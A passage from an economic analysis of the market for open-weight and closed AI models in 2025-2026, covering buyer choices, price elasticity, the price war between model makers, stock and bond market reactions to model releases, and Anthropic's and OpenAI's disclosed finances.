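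These figures measure how much buyers cared about things other than price and test scores, some of which may be worth paying for. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they couldn't separate the possible reasons for buyers' choices. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, so the calculation treats a small group as typical of everyone. It also leaves out the cost of switching and assumes that test scores predict success on each customer's own work. If a closed model costs $0.60 more per task but succeeds 3 percentage points more often than its scores suggest, it is the right choice whenever succeeding rather than failing is worth more than $20.

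The third study, *State of AI*, used OpenRouter's own records, but not the text of the requests. It found that open models had reached about a third of use by late 2025, and it described roughly 30% as the equilibrium. Chinese open models started at around 1% and averaged 13% over the year.

### Why buyers paid more for the same score

The tests probably missed some differences in quality. Demirer and colleagues used an index that combined eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding, reasoning and following instructions. None had a model work through a long job on its own, where small differences add up. A closed model may also be better than an open one with the same scores on public tests, since open models do worse on private tests.

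Demand for older models provides similar evidence. Demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained substantial after Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored higher and had the same price. Under the buyer's rule, nobody had a reason to stay with the older model. Either it was better at some jobs, or customers had built their software around it and didn't want to repeat their testing.

Some buyers don't trust open models. Nagle told Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that companies had legitimate worries about reliability, regulation and security, for example because DeepSeek is based in China. He thought other worries were mistaken, such as the fear that using an open model makes private data public. Using a Chinese model through an American host can address some of these concerns. Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, reported in OnlyCFO's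 *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that American-headquartered companies were running 44% of the tokens on Chinese-built models in the autumn of 2026. Their customers could use a Chinese model without sending data to a Chinese company, though they still had to trust the model itself.

Nagle also pointed to switching costs, because firms refine their software around a closed model and keep building on it. This explains less on OpenRouter, where changing models takes little technical work. OpenAI discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models there, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reported that daily use of Terra rose 5.6 times and of Luna 13.8 times, while use of Sol, which stayed at its list price, rose only 1.1 times. Terra and Luna took most of their gain in share from other developers' models. Nearly a third of the people who tried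 a discounted model kept using one.

OpenRouter users don't seem to have a strong habit of staying with one model either. The investor Tunguz (2025) found in the platform's figures that most models lose 60% to 70% of their users within a month. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 40% to 50%, while GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek R1 kept 25% to 35%.

Lisk (2026), in student research at New York University, found that OpenRouter's users did switch models, but mostly from one open model to another or from one closed model to another. A 10% rise in one model's price increased the use of another model of the same type by about 1.3%, and of a model of the other type by less than 0.1%. The exact numbers are uncertain because Lisk had to assume the size of the market outside OpenRouter. Still, a ratio of about 15 to 1 is hard to explain by inertia alone. People who will swap one closed model for another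 but not for an open one probably believe that open models differ in some way the tests don't measure.

Inertia is a better explanation for larger firms. In any month, more than half of the Azure customers that Demirer and colleagues studied used only one model. Most of the firms that used several still sent over 90% of their tokens to one. But the only widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so these firms also had less to choose from.

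OpenRouter's customers are unusual in other ways. Demirer and colleagues note that they are mostly app developers, many at young companies, and that programming made up nearly half of recent use. Nagle thought the platform attracted people more willing than most to try open models, while Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, described its users as developers eager to be at the frontier. Both descriptions could fit people who like trying new models. This mix of customers makes OpenRouter a poor guide to what an insurance company, for example, would buy.

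### What happens when prices fall

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price changes by 1%. If it is larger than one, ignoring the minus sign, a price cut raises total spending. The industry calls this the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. With an elasticity of 1.11, a 10% price cut raises use by about 12% and spending by about 1%. With an elasticity of 0.78, the same cut raises use by about 9% and lowers spending by about 2%.

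Better models tend to cost more, so comparing expensive models with cheap ones makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues avoided this by comparing companies that host the same open model at different prices. Their simplest estimate of price sensitivity was 0.55. Controlling for the model raised it to 1.08, and also controlling for each host's general appeal raised it to 1.11. The last estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 1.5.

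Even 1.11 is probably too high for the market as a whole. Switching hosts is very easy because the customer gets the identical model, and OpenRouter's software often chooses a cheaper host automatically. Demirer and colleagues concluded that lower prices were unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. Lisk's estimate for individual models was 0.78.

Over longer periods, use has grown far more than price cuts could explain. According to OnlyCFO, the average price on OpenRouter fell from $0.77 to $0.14 per million tokens between January 2025 and September 2026, while weekly use rose from about half a trillion tokens to 164 trillion. Weekly spending therefore grew from roughly $400,000 to $23 million. Much of the growth in use must have come from OpenRouter's own expansion and the arrival of AI agents.

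Corporate spending on language models first seemed to confirm the Jevons paradox and then to contradict it. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that this spending had doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September* later reported that token spending by Ramp's business customers rose 42% in July but only 1.5% over August and September, while use kept growing. OpenAI halved some of its prices in September, and companies were sending more of their work to cheaper models. Spending then rose 8.9% in the month to 23 October.

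Glyman concluded that the Jevons paradox no longer held, though he said new models might revive it. Kedrosky went further, writing in late November that spending on OpenRouter had flattened and that elasticity was approaching zero. But with an elasticity of zero, buyers would use no more tokens when prices fell, so spending would fall instead of staying flat. If only prices are changing, flat spending means that use is rising about as fast as prices are falling, an elasticity of about one. That is close to what Demirer and colleagues found a year earlier.

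### The shift to open models in 2026

The supposed equilibrium of 30% lasted only a few months. In May 2026, according to Hindustan Times, OpenRouter's customers used about as many tokens from the top Chinese developers, whose models are mostly open, as from the top American ones. In June, use of the American developers' models rose by two-thirds while use of the Chinese developers' models tripled, so the Chinese share of the combined total grew from about half to nearly two-thirds.

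The change was even faster on another marketplace, Vercel's AI Gateway. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reported that open models went from 13% of the gateway's tokens in April to 56% in August. Open models received only 14% of the spending, while Anthropic alone received 64%.

| Period | Marketplace | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Source |
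|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | about 20% | under 5% | Nagle and Yue |
| December 2025 | OpenRouter | 25% | no figure | Demirer and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 13% | no figure | TechCentral.ie |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | 14% | TechCentral.ie |
| Late September 2026 | OpenRouter | about 60% | 26% | OnlyCFO |

Token counts exaggerate the shift to open models because agents, which overtook people as the main source of OpenRouter's tokens in February, send the same text to a model many times, usually at a steep discount. But open models' share of spending on OpenRouter also rose, from under 5% to 26%. On Vercel, the average closed token cost about eight times as much as the average open one in August, yet customers still used closed models for 44% of their tokens.

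The buyer's rule also applies within a single company's range. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cost about half as much per token as Claude Fable 5. Nine out of ten Vercel teams that had been using Fable 5 cut back on it in August, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Fable 5's share of spending fell from 13.2% to 4.9%. But some customers want the newest model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, and within two days of its release in September it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models.

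By the end of October, closed models also offered the best value at most budgets. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) estimated each model's capability and cost per task, then identified the most capable model available at each of 201 budgets, ranging from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost per task. An open model was the most capable at 41% of the budgets at the end of June, but at only 3% on 31 October. Village, a company that sells data tools, attributes the change to three cheap closed models: GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra from OpenAI, and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic.

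The 3% figure depends on the range of budgets included. When Village extended the range to much cheaper and much more expensive tasks, the open share rose to 16%, because very small open models still lead on value for the cheapest tasks. Village also weighted every budget equally, regardless of how much customers spend at each. The general pattern looks more reliable than the exact figure. Open models have led on value several times since 2024, usually after one strong, cheap release, and each time their share fell by about half or more by the next quarter.

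Customers on OpenRouter did not quickly return to closed models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November, although that was 6.7% less than the week before. At the start of December, DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reported that DeepSeek alone had processed 100 trillion tokens in a week and that Chinese models had about two-thirds of the traffic.

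In 2025 Nagle and Yue found customers paying more for closed models that scored lower than open ones. If Village's estimates are right, many customers may now be making the opposite mistake, using an open model when a closed one would do better for the same money. But an agent that rereads the same long files can be much cheaper to run on DeepSeek than Village's test costs suggest, because hosts charge very little for repeated text. The open model may still be the better buy for that work.

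## How free weights limit what model makers can charge

An open model can hold down the price of a closed one even if few people use the open one, as long as the closed model's customers could switch to it.

### The price ceiling

Anyone with enough computing power can host an open-weight model and sell access to it. A host that charges much more than its computing costs will lose customers to others offering the identical model, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing. A buyer who can get the open model at that price will pay at most the frontier premium on top of it for a closed one. In the terms of the buyer's rule, the most a closed maker can charge per task is

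c + (P − p) × (V + L)

where c is the open model's price, P and p are the success rates of the closed and open models, and V + L is the stake.

Suppose again that Claude Fable succeeds 80% of the time and an open model costing $0.04 succeeds 60% of the time. For a buyer with a $50 stake, Fable's premium is 0.2 × $50 = $10, so the ceiling on its price is $10.04. Fable cost $2.75 per task, and this buyer would still have chosen it if Anthropic had tripled that price.

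Now suppose a new open model succeeds 75% of the time at the same price. Fable's advantage shrinks to 5 points, the premium to $2.50 and the ceiling to $2.54. At $2.75, Fable becomes too expensive for this buyer, although it hasn't changed. Anthropic could cut its price by at least 21 cents or release a better model. The better model would be worth $2.75 to this buyer if it succeeded just over 80.4% of the time, but it would need to succeed 95% of the time to bring the ceiling back to $10.04. If an open model succeeded 90% of the time, even a perfect closed model would have a ceiling of only $5.04. A maker that wants to keep its prices high then has to find harder jobs, where open models still fail often.

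OpenAI's 2026 prices show how quickly a given level of capability can get cheaper. In March, the company charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output for GPT-5.4, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. The open model GLM-5.2 matched that score in June. By the end of July, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna also scored 51 at its highest setting. Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20, 8% of GPT-5.4's March prices.

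Makers can charge less to buyers with smaller stakes, which is one reason they sell several sizes of model. Open models' share of use is a poor measure of their effect on prices, because they limit what makers can charge even buyers who don't switch. The buyer with the $50 stake never switched to an open model, but Anthropic still couldn't have charged that buyer $11.

The maker of a closed model may also charge much less than the ceiling set by open models. If two makers sell equally good closed models, competition between them can lower prices even without open models.

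### How hard the hosts compete

Free weights limit a model maker's prices most when the companies hosting the model compete hard, which they don't always do. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices on his blog, found seven providers already offering it on OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

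K3's size and licence both limited competition among hosts. Its files took up 1.56 terabytes, which probably kept out the smallest hosts. Any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If Moonshot charges for those agreements, the fee adds to the host's costs and raises the limit on what makers of closed models can charge.

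Even competition among hosts may not bring the price down to the cheapest host's cost. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a platform on which hosts bid for customers' requests. The cheapest host that meets the required quality wins and is paid the second-lowest bid, so its margin is the difference between its own cost and the runner-up's. In the tests, that margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the quality required. Hosts on the real market seem to face weaker pressure to cut prices, since Demirer and colleagues found that when a host did so, its use rose only slightly more than in proportion to the cut.

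The cost of computing can also rise. In *Downward momentum on AI prices could be coming*, Hao Yang, head of AI at the software company Splunk, told Higgins that the industry was "very much supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained" in November 2026. When chips are scarce, hosts pay more for them and charge more for open models, which lets makers of closed models charge more too.

### Easy switching and its limits

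Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that makers of closed models will struggle to keep their customers. Facebook's users can't easily leave because their friends are there, and similar network effects protect Uber and Booking.com. But a firm that uses a model through an API only sends tokens and gets tokens back, so it can switch providers by changing a setting.

A firm might therefore be willing to pay far more than it has to in order to keep its access to a frontier model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model at the time, at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. Although the alternative was much cheaper, many customers thought a better model was worth about 22 times as much per token. A reader of their essay objected that Chinese open models were falling further behind, citing the US government's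 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the reader is right, the most that frontier model makers can charge is rising, however easy it is to switch.

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, makes the most detailed case against easy switching. Taboga argues that customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. The rest includes software that manages the model's work, connections to search engines and databases, computing capacity and contractual guarantees. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, bundles many of these, and publishing a rival model's weights doesn't reproduce them.

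A firm that has built its work around one model also has to pay to switch, which raises the ceiling more for firms that use the model less. Suppose moving to the open model would cost $20,000 in rebuilding and testing. Spread over 100,000 tasks, that adds 20 cents to the $2.54 ceiling, but over 10,000 tasks it adds $2. Heavy users are therefore likely to leave first. Taboga cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

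Trust protects makers of closed models most in finance, health care, law and government, where customers need a company they can hold liable. No company takes on that liability when customers download a model and run it themselves, but an American company that hosts the same model can.

The most disputed advantage is the data that providers gain from customers' use of their models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo acknowledge that Google beat Microsoft in search with such data, but they say corporate contracts usually bar AI companies from training on customers' data. They think the advantage may still hold in coding.

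Competitors may also be able to gain the benefit through distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3. Taboga doubts that copying works well for long tasks, because small mistakes add up over many steps and an imitating model hasn't learned to recover from its own. He concludes that the value of the data advantage is still uncertain.

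Moonshot's limited computing capacity protected closed model makers from K3 only briefly. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of the launch because it couldn't meet demand. Once it published the weights, other companies could run the model for customers, subject to its licence.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for it, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. For work like that in the tests, R1 left model makers almost no room to charge a premium, and the most they could charge fell to a small fraction of OpenAI's price.

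DeepSeek also reported training costs of only about $5.6 million for the base model and $294,000 for the later reinforcement learning stage, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. Stanford University estimated that training cost $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's base-model figure left out earlier research and experiments, and later analyses questioned its claims. But if DeepSeek's claims were even roughly right, AI companies might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed.

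K3 affected the price ceiling mainly by raising the open alternative's success rate, whereas R1 had sharply lowered the alternative's price. K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 70% less than Claude Fable 5 and 40% to 50% less than GPT-5.6 Sol. But it used about 130 million output tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, twice the median model's 63 million. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with Sol, $5,631 with Fable and $712 with the older open model GLM-5.2. K3 was also less than half as fast as Sol or Fable.

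| Share or index | 24–27 January 2025 | 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no figure | −35.1% |

The overall market fell by almost the same amount both times, but the biggest losers were different. Taboga thinks investors took R1 as a sign that AI would need fewer chips, a fear that chip sales over the next eighteen months did not support. He thinks they took K3 as a sign of another credible supplier. That would hurt Zhipu AI, the company behind GLM-5.2, most directly, because K3 had just replaced its model as the best open one. Alibaba and Tencent also publish strong open models, but they can use them in their own large businesses, and their shares barely moved.

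These movements can't show what either release caused. Both periods fell in an earnings season, when companies report their results, and the July one also coincided with a wider fall in chip stocks and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga did not try to separate these effects, and warns that the effects of the releases may even have been larger than the falls.

The contrast between the losers is also weaker than it looks. Zhipu and MiniMax have no share prices for January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt them as much as K3 did. Anthropic and OpenAI were still private in July 2026. Futures tied to their value fell by 1.8% and 5.0%, but those futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where prices can be unreliable.

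### Bond yields around model releases

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) uses US government bond yields to study how investors responded to 47 AI model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. A bond's yield is the return an investor earns by buying it at the current price. Long-term yields partly reflect what investors expect of growth and inflation. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around releases of mostly closed models.

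Björkegren used a regression to estimate how far the daily change in bond yields departed from its usual trend on each day from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, with separate estimates for open and closed models. Added up over the window, the daily estimates showed yields on 30-year bonds falling by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around a typical closed release and rising by 0.11 to 0.15 points around a typical open one. When he pooled all the releases, the two movements roughly cancelled out.

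The difference between open and closed releases held up in most of his checks. A model's test scores, distance from the frontier and country of origin did not explain it. The rise around open releases was less certain, and in one check most of it was within the range that random dates would produce.

The method also assumes that nothing else that moves bond yields tends to coincide with releases. The 31-day windows around 47 releases total 1,457 days, but the period has only about 700 trading days, so a day falls inside two windows on average. The regression divides each day's yield movement between overlapping windows by assuming that their effects add up.

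Björkegren suggests that open models might lead more firms to borrow and invest, or change investors' expectations of growth or catastrophe. Neither explanation depends on the price ceiling. His tests on technology shares are more relevant to it. In 2023 and 2024, shares of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but the estimates were imprecise, and in the full sample Google and Amazon did slightly better around open releases.

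### The price war of 2026

Model prices are better evidence of pressure on closed makers. In June 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, which Semafor put at roughly 50 times DeepSeek V4's price. In July, Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot released cheaper competitors within eight days, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of the mid-sized Terra by 20%.

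Anthropic and OpenAI then took turns cutting prices. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at 20% less than its predecessor, and within hours OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol. In November Anthropic cut its top price to $8 and $40 with Fable 5.2, and about a week later OpenAI set the same price for GPT-6.2 Astra. The prices in the table come from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026), Willison, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

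| Model line | Price in June or July 2026 (input / output) | Price of newest version by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fable | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| OpenAI Astra | not yet on sale | $8 / $40 |
| Anthropic Opus | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
| OpenAI Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 |
| Anthropic Haiku | $1 / $5 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| OpenAI Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Moonshot Kimi (open) | $3 / $15 | $2 / $10 |

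The prices of the cheapest closed models fell by about 90%, and the price of Anthropic's most expensive one fell by 20%. OpenAI's top price rose, because Astra cost more than Sol had in June. We would expect this pattern if free weights limit prices, since open models already do simple jobs nearly as well as closed ones, so model makers can charge almost no premium for those jobs. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a similar pattern before the price war. The price of the cheapest class of models had been halving every 1.1 years and that of the middle class every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed no clear trend.

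Falling costs are the other possible explanation. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the company's July price cuts to efficiency. It reports a 20% reduction in the cost of serving its models and a gain of more than 15% in the efficiency of producing tokens. Together those would save about 30%, well short of the 80% price cut. OpenAI also credits better routing of requests and models that take a more direct path to an answer, but gives no figures for these. Efficiency also can't explain why OpenAI passed the savings on to customers, since a maker without competitors could have kept them as profit.

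Open models were probably a major reason for Luna's price cut. Woolf notes that at its old price Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost $0.435 and $0.87. At the top of the market, Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have set prices in response to each other. Fable and Astra cost the same as each other in September and again in November, both times far more than the best open model. In *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, said the two companies were driving down their own ability to profit from AI.

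Closed models can limit the price of open ones too. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it charged a third less than it had for K3 and the same as OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Some of the low prices were meant to be temporary. Google launched two of its Gemini 4 models at $2 and $10 but scheduled those prices to double on 1 December, and Forkast reported that the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash would double on 1 January. But Anthropic cancelled a planned increase for Claude Sonnet 5 in August.

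According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Cheaper, not catching up* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, the median closed model still cost 5.6 times as much as the median open one in early November, before any adjustment for quality. The analysis also claims that this gap hasn't changed since 2023, but that is doubtful because it compares the November prices of older and newer models rather than the prices customers paid in earlier years.

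### Token prices and the cost of a finished task

The ceiling that free weights put on prices applies to the cost of a finished task. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argued that for agents, this cost depends more on how many steps they take and how often they fail than on the token price.

A price cut can be smaller than it looks. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens, a third less than Sonnet 4.6, but also changed how the model divides text into tokens. Willison found that the English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights came to 2,356 tokens with Sonnet 4.6 and 3,341 with Sonnet 5, so processing it cost only about 5% less.

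Models with the same token price can also have very different running costs. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but running the Artificial Analysis tests cost $13,129 with Fable and $5,324 with Astra. If the two were equally good at a buyer's tasks, OpenAI could charge about two and a half times as much per token before Astra cost more to use. In November, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Muse Ember all cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At the same high effort setting, the average task cost 25 cents with Haiku, 10 cents with Luna and 12 cents with Ember. Ember scored about as high as Haiku and well above Luna.

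Providers keep text that an agent rereads in a cache and charge less for it. This discounted price often matters more than the headline prices. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it kept the headline prices and cut the cache price by 75%, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Woolf estimated that this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use for coding, because cached tokens make up 96% to 99% of the total.

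That seems to confuse the share of tokens with the share of the bill. Willison published his figures for the day Fable 5 came out. His 57.6 million cached tokens were about 98% of his total and accounted for $57.60 of his $83 bill. The September cut would have saved him about $43, or 52%. At Fable 5.2's prices, the same tokens would have cost about $32, if Anthropic still charges 25% extra for storing text in the cache. Fable's headline price fell by 20% between June and November, but the cost of this day's work fell by about 60%.

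## What the makers of the best models keep

A maker can cut its prices and still keep its profit if its own costs fall as fast. Outsiders could only guess at the leading AI companies' costs until the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it could sell shares to the public. The main document is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus submitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. It covers the first half of the year, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter.

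### Where each dollar went

Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion running Claude for paying customers. That left about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It still made an operating loss of $693 million, because serving customers was one of its smaller costs. The table shows where each dollar of revenue went.

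| Cents per dollar of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 88 | 15 |
| Partner fees and marketing | 10 | 19 |
| Computing for training, research and internal use | 103 | 36 |
| Everything else, including salaries | 83 | 34 |
| Total costs | 284 | 104 |
| Operating loss | 184 | 4 |

The first three rows are based on figures in Tom's Hardware, and the fourth is what remains of the operating losses in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The third row is partly an estimate. Tom's Hardware started with Anthropic's total computing bill of $8.95 billion, then subtracted the cost of serving paying customers and up to $640 million for free Claude users.

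Only the first two rows grow more or less automatically with sales. The cost of training doesn't, and in the first half of 2025 the company's revenue was too small to cover it. A year later, revenue was 14 times as large and spending on computing for research was about five times as large, so that computing took 36 cents of each dollar of revenue, down from 103.

The 85 cents may be misleading, though, because Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the bill between serving and research. Assigning another $1 billion to serving would have lowered the 85 cents to 79 without changing the operating loss. Anthropic also had less computing than its customers wanted to buy, which Tom's Hardware thinks held serving costs down. A company short of chips has little reason to offer discounts, and Anthropic may not keep 85 cents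 once the chips it has ordered arrive.

### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the same six months was $80.7 billion, more than a hundred times the operating loss. Convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares, and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the net loss (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026).

Suppose a company worth $100 billion borrows $1 billion through a note that converts into 1% of its shares. If the company's value triples, those shares are worth $3 billion, and accounting rules require the company to record a $2 billion loss, although it hasn't paid anyone anything. Anthropic's losses of this kind rose from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025 as its valuation grew.

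The charge matters to earlier shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company once the notes convert. But it concerns how investors divide a gain among themselves, so the operating result is the right measure of what a model maker keeps from its customers' money.

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used up only about $9.4 billion since its founding. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts the company's operating cash flow at $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and considers it profitable for the purposes that matter most.

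### The third quarter and the bills ahead

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then a loss of $567 million in the third on revenue of $16.96 billion. It attributed the reversal mainly to $5 billion of computing secured through short-term deals, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). It also took a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations.

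The donation charge seems to explain more of the reversal than the company's account suggests. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out such charges, rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. The items it leaves out must therefore have grown by about $1.8 billion, which is more than the entire $1.5 billion swing from profit to loss. The expensive computing shows up in the adjusted margin, which fell from 19% to 15%, and in Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing, which fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.71.

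Anthropic's bills will get much larger. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to pay about $447.5 billion of that before December 2030. That is just over $100 billion a year, while its revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments because those contracts have no fixed amounts, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

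Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $70 billion in payments due within twelve months. If partner fees and marketing keep taking 19% of revenue, and other costs, excluding the donation charge, stay at their third-quarter level, Anthropic would need roughly $100 billion of revenue over those twelve months to break even. Sales would have to grow by about 15% a quarter. They grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, so the coming year looks manageable. On the same assumptions, if sales stopped growing, Anthropic would lose about $25 billion, which it could cover from its $132 billion of cash and investments.

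The years after that are more worrying. Understanding AI (2026) concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending commitments, and raises the possibility that demand for its coding tool, Claude Code, is close to saturation. Some of the contracts let Anthropic leave early, but most don't.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI had not published a prospectus by November 2026, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors. Its revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, and its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Revenue grew by about $3.3 billion from the second quarter and spending by about $4.1 billion, but the loss per dollar of revenue shrank from $1.50 to $1.09.

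OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes share-based pay. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts that pay at $2.6 billion for the quarter. The closest Anthropic figure is probably its adjusted profit of $2.5 billion. Including share-based pay, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion and Anthropic lost $567 million. The gap between the two companies is about $13 billion a quarter on either measure.

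Their revenues are harder to compare. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). In 2025 the partners' fees came to about 7.6% of Anthropic's revenue, based on Reuters figures that Peterson cites. Deducting those fees would lower Anthropic's revenue and costs by the same amount, so its operating result would not change.

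OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were similarly capable in the autumn and sold at the same price, so a difference in capability can't account for $13 billion. The difference in their customers is a likelier reason. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, only 8.5% of its weekly users, and OpenAI has to run its models for the rest as well. It began showing them advertisements in February and said in August that these were on course to bring in $1 billion a year. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and its coding tool helped it overtake OpenAI's sales in 2026. OpenAI has also been shifting towards businesses, which now provide more than half of its revenue.

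OpenAI's forecasts also warrant some caution. In October it put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

### What the valuations require

In the spring of 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion, based on profits that neither company has yet made. Peterson calculated the revenue each company would need to justify its valuation.

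The method values a company as all the cash it will ever generate, with later cash counting for less. Peterson multiplies each year's revenue by the cash margin, the share left after operating costs, taxes and investment, then discounts the result. At 15% a year, $1.15 next year is worth $1 today. He does this for ten years, adds a single sum for all later years, and finds the year-ten revenue that makes the total equal the price.

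Peterson's stricter case for Anthropic requires $1.469 trillion of revenue in year ten, which at a 25% margin gives $367 billion of cash. He assumes that cash then grows 2% a year forever, reaching about $375 billion in year eleven. Dividing that by 13%, the discount rate minus the growth rate, gives a lump sum of $2.9 trillion. Discounted over ten years at 15%, the lump sum is worth $712 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the $965 billion therefore depends on what happens after 2036.

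The other assumptions are that annual revenue starts at $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic and grows by a constant percentage, and that margins start at −10% and improve steadily. The table shows how much the answer depends on the discount rate and the final margin.

| Discount rate and final cash margin | OpenAI, year ten | Anthropic, year ten | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 25% | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion | $2.79 trillion |
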